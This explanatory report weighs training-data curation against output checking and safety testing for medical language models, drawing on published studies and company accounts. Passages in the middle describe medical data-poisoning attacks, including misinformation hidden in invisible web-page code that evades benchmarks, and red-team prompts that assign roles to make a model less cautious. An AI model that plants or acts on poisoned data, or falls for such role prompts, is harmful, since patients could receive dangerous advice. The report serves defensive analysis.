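# How AI developers divide limited resources between curating training data and checking outputs

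## What is being divided, and what does each kind of spending do?

A large language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of existing text. Its answers are sometimes wrong and occasionally dangerous. Developers can try to reduce these problems through data curation, which means choosing, cleaning, labelling, buying, generating or removing the material a model learns from. They can also look for faults in the finished model, through work that includes output verification (any check on what a trained model produces) and safety testing (trials for dangerous abilities or harmful behaviour). Money, computing power and expert time are limited, so more of one activity usually means less of another.

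A developer of a medical question-answering model might divide a fixed annual budget among four kinds of work. Data curation could mean paying doctors to correct old consultations used as training examples. Fact-checking compares the claims in each answer with a drug database or another source outside the model. In human review, clinicians judge answers, either to block bad ones or to count them. Safety testing could mean hiring people to try, before launch, to get the model to suggest a lethal dose. Fact-checking and human review are the two main forms of output verification.

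*SafeMed-R1* (Ding, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese medical model project in which nearly all of the reported expert effort went into data rather than reading outputs. Over two months, 160 physicians from 14 specialties reviewed 362,130 candidate training items, each a question with an answer and a written chain of reasoning, and kept 311,088. The team also assembled about 10,000 hostile prompts and trained the model on eight H200 processors. Two senior clinicians and one pharmacist judged the finished model's answers by hand on 30 reconstructed medication cases.

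### From raw text to release

Training has two parts. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. In post-training, the developer uses examples, human preferences or graded attempts to shape how the model answers.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report*, describe the full development of a medical model that Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, already offers to the public. They started from a general-purpose model and gathered about one trillion tokens (word fragments) of textbooks, clinical guidelines, drug inserts and similar material. They graded each source from A to E by its medical authority, then used the grades to filter both the training material and the documents that the model looks up while answering. Spending at this stage addresses gaps and errors in the model's knowledge. When the team added structured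 medical facts, rewritten as ordinary sentences, accuracy on its probe questions rose from 39% to about 61%.

Post-training needs less data, but the data has to be better. Li and colleagues prepared more than 400,000 instruction examples covering 112 tasks. For a later stage, they sampled several candidate answers to each question, selected the best automatically and had medical experts correct it. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question many times and an automated verifier, a program that grades outputs, scores every attempt. For diagnosis, the verifier first applied a fixed rule that checked whether the answer matched the correct disease code, then used a language model to handle synonyms and incomplete labels. Adding the language model improved diagnosis by 3 percentage points over the rule alone. The verifier's scores were used to update the model,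 so this output checking was part of training.

Faults can also enter through the post-training examples. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) examines a public set of 100,000 medical questions and answers. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, score the items for safety, and it rated only 27.68% of them relatively safe. Doctors might have scored them differently, but by this estimate, a developer who trained on the original answers would have been teaching the model a lot of questionable advice. The researchers had the same model rewrite 45,000 of the answers, and clinicians then reviewed 25,000 of the rewritten ones.

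Safety testing, which happens mostly between training and release, involves threat models and red-teaming. A threat model is a written account of who or what could cause harm through a system and how, with estimates of the harm's likelihood and severity. For a medical chatbot, it might list a patient who misreads a dose, a teenager looking for a way to overdose and a supplement seller who plants false studies online. Red-teaming is safety testing in which testers try to make the model fail. For example, Ding and colleagues assembled prompts in which a simulated user asks for prescriptions the model has no authority to write, or assigns it a role meant to make its answers less cautious.

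Once the model is in use, developers apply fact-checking and human review to individual answers, either before they reach the user or afterwards on a sample.

### Which faults each kind of spending can reach

A false dosing rule in the training data can appear in any answer that involves the drug for as long as the model is in use. Correcting the rule before training helps all of those answers. Checking outputs works on one answer at a time and doesn't change the model, so the same error can reappear in another user's answer. A safety test shows the developer whether a whole class of fault exists, but it doesn't stop any errors, so the developer has to spend more to deal with the fault.

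Output checks can miss the effects of bad training data. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a popular training dataset, with medical misinformation, or one token in 100,000. Models trained on the altered set were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they scored as well as clean models on the public benchmarks routinely used to grade medical models, so a developer that spent its whole testing budget on those benchmarks would have missed the problem.

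The team then screened the models' outputs against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations between things such as drugs and diseases, and caught 91.9% of the harmful content. About one harmful passage in twelve got through and would have become an escaped error, a faulty output that passes every check and reaches a user. About 20% of the screen's alarms were false, a share calculated from the 91.9% catch rate and the screen's F1 score of 85.7%, which combines the share of harmful text caught with the share of alarms that were correct. According to NYU Langone, the New York medical centre where some of the researchers work, the screen runs in near-real time on consumer-grade hardware, so it need not be expensive.

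Better curation might have prevented the problem if anyone could have found the bad text. But the researchers also showed that an attacker can hide a fake article in a web page's invisible code, where a human reader would never see it. The output check was therefore useful even though the fault lay in the data. Its weakness is that someone has to keep running it on every answer.

### One-time costs, repeated costs and what the next dollar buys

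Data curation is almost entirely a fixed cost, which a developer pays once per model however many questions people ask. Human review is almost entirely a per-output cost, which the developer pays again for every output checked.

In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark of real patients' questions, automated grading by GPT-4o cost $30.98 for 4,740 medical answers, or about 0.65 cents each. Generating the answers with five different models cost $20.03 in total, less than grading them. At the same rate, a service that gives one million answers a year would pay about $6,500 to grade all of them, and one that gives 100 million would pay about $650,000. A $650,000 data-cleaning project costs the same for either service, so it looks too expensive for the small one but may well be worth the money for the large one.

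Suppose, for illustration, that a physician costs $120 an hour and needs three minutes to review an answer. Each review then costs $6, so $650,000 buys roughly 108,000 reviews, enough for about one in every 900 answers at the larger service. A physician's review is not equivalent to the GPT-4o check, because GPT-4o only had to compare each answer with one a physician had already written. That works for measuring a model, but a new question from a new patient has no physician's answer to compare against. According to *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering* (2025), a survey of evaluation methods, automated filters can detect overtly harmful medical answers, but subtler cases need expert reviewers.

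A checker can itself require a fixed amount of work before it checks any outputs. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that only labels medical answers safe or unsafe. Before the model could verify outputs, its developers had to curate training data for it: medical cases, candidate answers, a label for each and, where they had one, a reason.

Opportunity cost is what a developer gives up by using a resource one way instead of another. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) gives an example. The researchers had a fixed number of physician hours to judge 888 answers, from four chatbots that each answered the same 222 questions. They had only one physician judge each answer because they wanted a wider range of questions, and a second opinion on every answer would have cut the number of questions roughly in half. As a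 result, they could not tell how often two physicians would have disagreed about the same answer.

Marginal return is the harm avoided, or the value gained, by the next dollar spent on an activity. It can differ a great deal from the average return on the dollars already spent, and a budget should shift towards whichever activity has the higher marginal return. Marginal return is also hard to measure. On MedSafety, a benchmark from the SafeMed-R1 team, the base model scored 65.3. Training on the curated data brought it to 78.7, and further training with the hostile prompts brought it to 81.3. The benchmark covers the same nine safety topics as the team's training data, so the gain is probably overstated. On MedSafetyBench, a separate set of harmful requests on which a lower score is safer, the average went from 1.33 to 1.18 and then to 1.10. Someone deciding whether to pay for a third month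 of physician time would want to know what the last 50,000 audited items had added, but these scores only measure the return on whole training stages.

### Money, computing power and expert time

Measuring the whole budget in dollars works tolerably for computing power, which a developer can usually rent, but much less well for experts. Ding and colleagues report that at least two licensed clinicians approved every item they kept. If all of those approvals came from the 160 physicians, each physician gave about 3,900 in two months, or 65 a day without a day off. In an eight-hour day, that allows a little over seven minutes per approval, without counting the items that the physicians rejected. Nearly half of the physicians were residents in their first or second year. With a larger budget, the team could have rented more processors within days, but finding another 160 physicians would have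 taken longer.

Expert review also takes time, and spending more money does little to shorten it. The researchers collected the 888 chatbot answers in late 2024, and by the time physicians had finished judging them, the companies had updated the chatbots. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* acknowledges that nobody can quickly repeat manual red-teaming for each new version of a model.

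Developers therefore try to use computing power in place of experts. Li and colleagues found it costly to label factual errors manually, so they trained a grading model on expert-calibrated examples, let it score new answers, and sent the wrong or ambiguous scores back to human annotators. This lets experts' time cover more answers, but the grader still depends on their judgements and corrections. Taking people out of the process changes the product. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* describes largely automated quality control for its safety labels and reasons, and says this does not amount to independent physician validation of every reason.

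### Feigenbaum's quality costs

Manufacturers faced a version of this problem long before AI developers did. In 1956 Armand Feigenbaum, an engineer who ran manufacturing operations and quality control at General Electric, divided quality costs into three kinds in the *Harvard Business Review*. Prevention costs keep defects from occurring. Appraisal costs pay for inspection and testing. Failure costs come from the remaining defects, and they are internal if the factory catches the defect before shipping and external if the customer finds it. The American Society for Quality credits him with the first text to set out quality costs this way. In IndustryWeek's *Dr. Armand Feigenbaum on the Cost of Quality and the Hidden Factory* (1994), he put the total at 25% or more of sales in major American companies, most of it from failures. That was a consultant's estimate, but it explains his interest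 in prevention. Inspection never catches everything, so a firm that only adds inspectors keeps paying for both the inspectors and the failures.

In *A review of research on cost of quality models and best practices*, Schiffauerova and Thomson (2006) found that the scheme was still the most common method among companies that track quality costs, although most quality programmes do not track them. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) applies the scheme to software and splits appraisal into setup and execution costs, which is close to the distinction between fixed and per-output costs. The four uses of the medical developer's budget fit into the scheme as follows.

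| Spending | Feigenbaum's category | When the developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Data curation | Prevention | Once per model |
| Fact-checking | Appraisal | Once to build the checker, then for every output checked |
| Human review | Appraisal | For every output that a person reads |
| Safety testing | Appraisal | For each model version tested |

An answer that the developer blocks or rewrites is an internal failure, and an escaped error is an external one.

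These categories fit AI development only loosely in places. Safety testing, for example, moved from appraisal to prevention when Ding and colleagues used their 10,000 hostile prompts as training material. A deeper difficulty is that a model's faults are statistical. Scrapping a cracked axle removes the defect, but after a developer blocks a bad answer, the model still has some probability of giving it again, and may also answer the same question correctly on the next attempt. The developer has to control a failure rate that it can only estimate from samples. Thirty good answers in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

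Unlike Feigenbaum's customers, some users of a language model are trying to break it, and so are some of the people who write the web pages it learns from. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* examined 24 models under three threat models: someone deliberately retrains a model on harmful examples, someone plants harmful examples in its training data, or harmful examples slip in through imperfect curation. Only imperfect curation is a defect in Feigenbaum's sense, the kind that steady prevention can gradually reduce. Attackers can respond to prevention by planting their text in another source when a developer cleans up the first, and users can rephrase a request that the model refuses. A failure rate measured on ordinary patients' questions is therefore a poor guide to the rate under attack.

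## What do AI developers spend on these things now?

AI developers rarely publish what they spend. Those that do group their costs under headings such as computing, staff and sales, so outsiders have to infer how much goes on data curation, fact-checking, human review and safety testing. The evidence improved in 2026 because three developers sold shares to the public and had to disclose their finances. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, did so in January, and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, followed in the autumn.

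### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that American law requires before a public share sale, is dated 26 October 2026. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) updated it a week later, and press accounts of the amendment give third-quarter results.

Computing is Anthropic's largest expense. It covers cloud fees, data-centre space, equipment leases and energy, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO*, and came to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Anthropic's IPO filing also gives the cost of running Claude for paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* subtracted that cost and the most that free access could have cost from the total, and treated the remainder as research.

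| First half of 2026 | Amount | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | $8.95 billion | Anthropic |
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion at most | Anthropic (its "cost of revenue") |
| Free access to Claude | $0.64 billion at most | Estimate by Tom's Hardware |
| Training, research and internal use | $5.93 billion at least | Estimate by Tom's Hardware |

On these figures, at least 66% of the computing bill went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. That part would include generating training data and most tests of a model before release. Automated checks on live answers probably count as serving. If so, Anthropic spent less than $2.38 billion in those six months on checking answers to paying customers. The actual amount could be far lower, because the same money also paid for generating the answers.

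Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports that $5 billion of capacity came from short-term deals, which Anthropic described as much more expensive than its multi-year contracts. Over the first nine months of the year, computing made up $18.8 billion, or about 55%, of the $34.5 billion in operating expenses given in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*.

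The short-term deals affect the cost of additional safety work. Anthropic runs its processors as one shared pool, doesn't disclose how it divides them, and says that customers want more computing than it has. When it spends an hour of processor time on red-teaming, it therefore either can't sell that hour or has to replace it at the short-term price. The average cost per processor-hour would understate the cost of one more test.

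Under the long-term contracts, by contrast, Anthropic saves little cash by cancelling a safety test. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, the amendment put total obligations at $895.4 billion, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the part due within 12 months at $69.8 billion. Anthropic owes much of this whether or not it uses the capacity, so it is dividing processor-hours that it has already agreed to pay for.

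The filing also provides a check on earlier press figures. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, had used reports in The Information to estimate that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on computing in 2025, with $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for serving. That is fairly close to the $7.3 billion that The Wall Street Journal later took from the draft prospectus, in a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi. The estimate for total expenses was $9.7 billion, well below the roughly $12.65 billion implied by the revenue and operating loss that CNA reports from the filing. Depreciation may explain part of the gap, because the press reports used a measure of loss that excludes it.

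OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus, but Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked accounts with 2025 costs of $34 billion. Close to half of that went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Both sources suggest that OpenAI spent about $17 billion on computing in 2025, although the payments to Microsoft may cover other things too.

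### What research computing pays for

The training run that produces a released model uses a small part of a company's research computing. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) compared each company's total research computing with the estimated cost of its final runs.

| Company | Research computing | Share spent on final training runs |
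|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (October 2024 to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (July 2024 to June 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their share-sale documents, while OpenAI's is an earlier Epoch estimate. Denain and Wu matched the two Chinese companies' spending with models released one quarter later, since a company pays for the research some months before the release. They then estimated the cost of each final run from the number of arithmetic operations it needed:

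cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per processor-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a processor's peak speed that a run achieves. The H800 processor assumed for most of the models can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second. For ordinary training, Denain and Wu put utilisation between 15% and 35% and the hourly price between $1.50 and $3.00.

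A run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a size chosen for illustration, would need about 3.4 million processor-hours, since one processor at 25% utilisation performs about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour. At $2 per processor-hour, the run would cost $6.7 million. The cost falls to $3.6 million with the most favourable assumptions in the ranges and rises to $16.9 million with the least favourable. Denain and Wu drew 50,000 random combinations of the inputs to see how much this uncertainty affects their shares.

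MiniMax's result depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, which accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated final-run computing and may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2%, but that is an underestimate because the total still includes the research spending on Hailuo. The study also gives two different utilisation ranges for reinforcement learning, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. The lower range would make that part of training more expensive. Neither problem seems large enough to overturn the finding that most of the money went elsewhere.

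"Elsewhere" includes small experiments, models that were never released, and synthetic data (training material generated by a model). Synthetic data is part of data curation, but it uses the same processors as the experiments, and the published totals don't separate the two. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in this category in 2024. If a tenth of that went on synthetic data, the company spent about as much on computing to produce data as on its final training runs. The tenth is a guess, and the true share could be very different.

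### What people who make data cost

Developers also buy data from companies that hire people to write examples, solve problems and rate answers. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, by Zhu and Kang, compares the total estimated 2024 revenues of such companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, with the computing cost of leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1-405B. The revenues were about 3.1 times the computing cost.

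Human data can cost several times as much as the final training run and still cost less than research computing as a whole. The ratio includes only the computing for final runs, not for experiments, which Epoch's figures suggest are most of the bill. If a company spent 3.1 times its final-run cost on labelling, and final runs were 9.6% of its research computing costs, labelling would cost 3.1 × 9.6%, or about 30%, as much as research computing. If final runs were 22.6% of those costs, as at MiniMax, labelling would cost about 70% as much.

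Even 30% may be too high for a typical leading developer. Zhu and Kang compared the labelling companies' sales to all customers with a short list of models, and the ones they name include none from Google. But they also left out developers' own annotators and licensed text, which lowers the ratio. In a simpler comparison, Scale AI's 2024 revenue from all its customers was about $870 million, or about 17% of what OpenAI alone spent on research computing.

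The accounts of the two Chinese companies allow a rough test. Epoch AI divided their expenses into research computing, serving models, staff and a remainder, which most likely includes data bought from outside suppliers along with marketing, offices and other costs.

| Millions of dollars | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research computing | 142 | 183 |
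| Serving | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 48 | 72 |
| Remainder | 86 | 48 |

Scaled to a full year, the remainder is about $115 million at MiniMax and $96 million at Z.ai. Denain and Wu's shares imply that the final training runs cost about $32 million and $27 million. For labelling to cost 3.1 times those amounts, it would have to be around 86% of the remainder at both companies, which is hard to believe. The test is crude, because the periods overlap only partly and the two Epoch breakdowns don't fully agree. One puts MiniMax's spending on research computing at $141 million over twelve months, and the other puts it at $142 million over nine. Still, the test suggests that these two companies bought much less human data than the market-wide ratio implies.

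Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. If it did, MiniMax's training data may have cost less, because a company that trains on a stronger model's answers doesn't need to pay as many people to write them.

Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew by a factor of 1.3. They attribute most of the labelling growth to Mercor, which reportedly went from $1 million to $100 million in annualised revenue faster than any company before it, and they don't expect such growth to continue. The total market is unlikely to have grown 88-fold. Mercor's rise adds only about $99 million, and Scale AI alone earned $870 million in 2024, so all these companies together would have had to earn very little in 2023. The figure could instead be an average of the companies' separate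 growth rates. Bloomberg reported that Scale AI expected its revenue to grow from $870 million in 2024 to $2 billion in 2025, which is a more useful indication of growth, though it was the company's own forecast.

In two smaller cases, the estimated cost of the data depends heavily on the assumed price of one training example. MiniMax spent about $500,000 on computing to train its M1 model with reinforcement learning on roughly 140,000 examples. Zhu and Kang assumed that a human-made example would cost $100, which puts the data at $14 million, or 28 times the cost of computing. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, they estimated $60,000 for 600 annotations, compared with $360 for computing.

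MiniMax didn't report paying $100 an example, and checking existing material can be much cheaper than writing it. The SafeMed-R1 physicians had a little over seven minutes for each approval, and each item they kept needed two approvals. At the illustrative $120 an hour used earlier for a physician's time, that comes to about $30 an item. At that rate, the M1 examples would cost $4.2 million, still more than eight times the cost of the computing. The computing figure again covers only a single training run, and MiniMax also had to pay for earlier experiments.

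Labelling suppliers' revenue also combines two of the four kinds of spending without separating them. When a contractor rates a model's answers, the developer may use the ratings as training data, which is data curation, or to measure how often the model fails, which is human review.

### If the writers were paid

All these figures leave out the labour behind most pretraining text, because developers collect much of it from the web without paying the people who wrote it. In a 2025 position paper, *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM Should Be Its Training Data*, Nikhil Kandpal and Colin Raffel estimated the cost of paying people to write the training sets of 64 language models from scratch. Even assuming deliberately low wages, the data would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models.

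The sums get so large because there is so much text. Alibaba's QuarkMed team gathered about one trillion tokens of medical text, or perhaps 750 billion words. Paying people $5 an hour to write that much, at 1,000 words an hour, would cost roughly $3.75 billion, about half of what Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2025.

Kandpal and Raffel argue that the writers deserve compensation, and they estimate the value of that labour. Their estimate is a poor guide to what developers would pay if they had to, because most of the text already exists, written for other reasons, and an author can license the same article to ten developers. A market price could therefore be far below the cost of writing everything again. But the paper does explain why data looks so cheap in developers' accounts. If courts or licensing deals made developers pay even 1% of the rewriting cost, their data bill would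 be between a tenth of the training cost and ten times that cost.

### Safety staff and safety papers

Outsiders mostly have indirect evidence of what developers spend on safety testing. In the Bloomberg opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) estimated that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A large airliner seats perhaps 300 to 400. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi, so on Olson's rough count safety staff are a small minority.

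Turning that headcount into a share of spending would require several more numbers. Pay differs between teams, and some safety work goes to outside testers. An engineer who removes weapons instructions from training data may belong to a data team rather than a safety team. The biggest omission is computing, which was more than half of Anthropic's operating expenses in the first nine months of 2026. A team with 5% of the staff could use 1% or 20% of the research processors.

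Publication counts have a different problem, because companies choose what to publish. Leading developers keep secret most of the research that improves their main models, but they have much less reason to hide safety work. Suppose a company finishes 200 projects on model abilities and publishes 20 of them, while it finishes 40 safety projects and publishes 30. Safety makes up 60% of its papers but only 17% of its projects. Even the share of projects doesn't measure the share of resources, since one project may need a week of one researcher's time and another a month on thousands of processors. A count based only on Anthropic's main research page would also miss many of its safety results, which it puts on a separate alignment site.

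The text of a prospectus is even weaker evidence. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, notes that the November amendment added passages on AI safety. After reading the October version closely, thezvi judged that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to accept real costs for safety. That is one reader's judgement of how a company presents itself to investors, and it is compatible with either a large or a small safety budget. Proposals that developers spend a minimum share on safety would need much better accounts than these.

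The table sets out what the evidence covers for each kind of spending.

| Spending | Disclosed | Estimated | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data curation | Research computing at MiniMax and Z.ai, which includes synthetic data | Labelling revenue of 3.1 times final-run computing in 2024, by Zhu and Kang | How much each developer spends on synthetic data, labelling, licences and cleaning |
| Fact-checking | Anthropic's serving cost, a loose ceiling on automated checks for paying customers | Prices per answer from research, such as 0.65 cents for grading by GPT-4o | How many live answers developers check, and the total cost |
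| Human review | Total staff costs at MiniMax and Z.ai, which cover all employees | An unknown part of the labelling companies' revenue | Hours spent reading outputs, and how many of them stop errors before users see them |
| Safety testing | Total computing and staff numbers at Anthropic, with no separate safety figure | A rough count of safety staff, by Olson | Processor time, payments to outside testers and the total in dollars |

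## How should a fixed budget be split in principle?

Under a rule from economics, developers should divide a budget so that the last dollar spent on each activity avoids the same amount of harm. Suppose the last $1,000 of data cleaning avoided $3,000 of harm and the last $1,000 of fact-checking avoided $1,500. Moving $1,000 from fact-checking to cleaning would then avoid about $1,500 more harm. As the developer keeps moving money, the return on cleaning normally falls and the return on fact-checking rises, until the two are equal and moving more money would not help.

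*Cost-benefit analysis for optimization of risk protection under budget constraints* (Špačková and Straub, 2015) derives the rule for flood protection, where several regions share one budget. If the budget is large enough, each region should spend until its last euro avoids one euro of damage. If it is too small for that, every region should stop earlier, at the same higher return, such as three euros of damage avoided for the last euro spent. A central office can therefore announce the required return and let each region choose its own dykes.

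An AI company would have difficulty doing the same with its data, review and testing teams. Špačková and Straub assume that protecting one region has no effect on the risk in another, but data curation and output checks act on the same errors. The return on each therefore depends on how much the developer spends on the other, so the teams can't plan separately.

### When the rule gives the wrong answer

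The rule assumes that a developer can move money in small amounts, but often it can't. A publisher may license a medical database only as a whole, and a verifier may need thousands of labelled examples before it can check any answers.

Špačková and Straub's example, which uses hypothetical figures based on real case studies, shows how much this can matter. Protecting one small region to its present level costs €10,000 and avoids €400,000 of damage, a return of 40 to 1. Protecting a large region costs €10 million and avoids €48.4 million, a return of just under 5 to 1. An agency with €10 million that bought protection in order of return would pay for the small region first and then be €10,000 short for the large one. If it worked down the list and bought whatever it could still afford, it would avoid €8.75 million of damage. Spending everything on the large region would avoid more than five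 times as much. When costs come in large, indivisible amounts like these, a developer has to compare whole spending plans.

Returns can also rise before they fall. Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Resource allocation when projects have ranges of increasing returns*, study projects in which a little money achieves almost nothing, a moderate amount achieves a lot and further money adds less and less. In one example, two identical projects each have an expected benefit of x² ÷ (x² + 2(1 − x)²) when they receive x. With a total budget of 0.8, an equal split produces a benefit of 0.36, while giving everything to one project produces 0.89. The equal split satisfies the rule, because the last dollar has the same return in both projects, yet it is the worst possible way to divide the money. It becomes the best way only once the total exceeds about 1.2. A developer with a small safety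 budget may likewise do better to finish one good checker than to start three.

More often, nobody knows the returns. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026), a working paper, proposes learning them during use. In its setting, a developer has several verifiers of unknown quality, each with its own price, and an expensive source of correct verdicts, such as an expert. The proposed algorithm occasionally spends part of the budget on a correct verdict to learn which verifier suits which kind of answer, and it tries to keep wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers below set limits.

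Without such knowledge, no general formula is available. *NOVA* (2026), a working paper on using AI to make discoveries, considers a system that generates many candidate results and sends only some of them for verification. It concludes that the best split between generating and verifying depends on how well the system can rank its candidates before verification. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), another working paper, derives a formula for a related problem, how to divide a budget between training a grader and generating more attempts for it to grade. The formula relies on assumptions about how fast the grader's errors fall with training and how fast more attempts raise the chance of success. In the paper's results, graders that learn from labels on every reasoning step need less training data than graders that learn only from final answers, which leaves more of the budget for generating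 attempts.

### A small cost model

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. It covers one year of a service and adds up what the developer spends on curation, what it spends on checks and the harm from escaped errors:

T = D + cvN + N L p(D)(1 − qv)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| T | Total cost, including harm | To be minimised |
| D | Spending on data curation | Chosen by the developer |
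| v | Share of outputs checked | Chosen by the developer |
| N | Outputs in the year | 10 million |
| c | Cost of one check | $0.05 |
| q | Share of errors a check catches | 0.8 |
| L | Loss from one escaped error | $2, then $20 |
| p(D) | Share of outputs with an error after curation | p₀ ÷ (1 + D/k) |
| p₀ | Share of outputs with an error before curation | 0.05 |
| k | Curation spending that halves the error rate | $100,000 |

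Curation has diminishing returns under the formula for p(D). The first $100,000 cuts the error rate from 5% to 2.5%, and the next $100,000 only to about 1.7%. The model also assumes, generously, that checks never reject a good answer, that correcting a caught error is free, and that checks catch 80% of errors however clean the data is.

Checking one more output costs c. The output contains an error with probability p, the check catches that error with probability q, and catching it saves L. A check is therefore worth its price when

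p L q > c

If all outputs are equally risky, the developer should check either all of them or none, because checking is equally worthwhile for each.

For curation, the developer should keep spending until one more dollar reduces the harm by exactly one dollar. The derivative of the harm with respect to D gives the reduction from the next dollar, and setting it equal to 1 gives

N L p₀(1 − qv) ÷ [k(1 + D/k)²] = 1

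which rearranges to

D = k(√(N L p₀(1 − qv)/k) − 1)

If the square root is less than 1, even the first dollar of curation avoids less than a dollar of harm, so D should be zero.

### What the example shows

With no curation and no checks, the expected harm is $1 million a year when an escaped error costs $2, and $10 million when it costs $20. The table gives the results of three other plans, each with its best amount of curation. The last plan requires a way to sort outputs by risk, and its result is based on the assumption that the riskiest tenth contains 60% of the errors.

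| Thousands of dollars, rounded | Curation | Checks | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = $2, curation alone | 216 | 0 | 316 | 532 |
| L = $2, check everything | 41 | 500 | 141 | 683 |
| L = $2, check the riskiest tenth | 128 | 50 | 228 | 406 |
| L = $20, curation alone | 900 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| L = $20, check everything | 347 | 500 | 447 | 1,294 |
| L = $20, check the riskiest tenth | 621 | 50 | 721 | 1,392 |

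When each error costs $2, curation alone is cheaper than checking every output. Before any curation, a check costs 5 cents and saves an average of 8 cents (0.05 × $2 × 0.8), so it is worthwhile. Spending $216,000 on curation cuts the error rate to about 1.6%, and a check then saves only 2.5 cents, which is less than it costs.

If each error costs $20, the order reverses. Without checks, the developer would spend $900,000 on curation and bring the error rate down to 0.5%. Even then, a check would save 8 cents. The loss from an error has risen tenfold while the price of a check has stayed the same, and more curation can't offset this because each further dollar removes fewer errors. Checking everything becomes cheaper than curation alone when an escaped error costs more than about $4.10.

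When each error costs $2, the cheapest plan is to check only the riskiest tenth of outputs, because errors are concentrated there. After $128,000 of curation, about 13% of the risky outputs contain an error, so checking one saves 21 cents. Checking one of the others saves less than 2 cents. The plan costs about $126,000 less than curation alone, so the developer could pay up to 1.26 cents per output to have the outputs sorted by risk. The sorting doesn't have to be very good. If it is free, the plan beats curation alone as long as the riskiest tenth holds at least 19% of the errors. When each error costs $20, the other outputs are worth checking too, and checking everything costs about $98,000 less than checking only the riskiest tenth.

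*BudgetVerify* (2026), a working paper on financial questions, provides some evidence that selective checking works in practice. It trains a router, a program that chooses a low, medium or high level of verification for each answer. With all six base models tested, the router gave a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than applying one level to every answer. In some settings, it was at least as accurate as using the highest level every time, possibly because strong verifiers sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones.

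The cost model leaves out false alarms, which strengthen the case for selective checking. If checks wrongly flagged 1% of good answers and each false alarm cost $1 to resolve, each check would cost almost 1 cent more on average, adding nearly $100,000 to the cost of checking everything.

The number of outputs matters as much as the cost of an error. If there are 1 million outputs instead of 10 million, and each error costs $2, the developer should spend nothing on curation. Checking every output would cost $70,000, including the harm from remaining errors, compared with $100,000 for doing nothing. Curation becomes cheaper than checking at about 4.9 million outputs.

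In this example, a developer that adjusts its budget in small steps can also miss a better plan, because it can find that plan only by changing spending on curation and checks at the same time. At $2 an error, a developer that checks everything and spends $41,000 on curation has an error rate of about 3.5%. Each check costs 5 cents and saves 5.7 cents, so dropping a few checks would raise total costs. The last dollar of curation avoids a dollar of harm, so changing only the curation budget doesn't help either. But dropping all the checks and spending $216,000 on curation would save about $150,000.

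Now suppose the developer can spend only $100,000, and each escaped error causes $2 of harm. Spending the whole budget on curation leaves $500,000 of harm, while spending it all on checks of randomly chosen outputs leaves $840,000. If the developer can sort outputs by risk for free, splitting the budget evenly between curation and checks on the riskiest tenth leaves about $347,000.

In that last plan, each dollar spent on checks avoids $6.40 of harm, while the next dollar spent on curation would avoid $2.31. The developer still can't gain by moving money to checks, because it already checks every risky output and a dollar spent checking the others would avoid only 47 cents of harm. When an activity runs out of good uses for money, the last dollar spent on it can still avoid more harm than a dollar spent elsewhere. If the budget grew, the extra money should go to curation.

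### Gordon and Loeb's limit on spending

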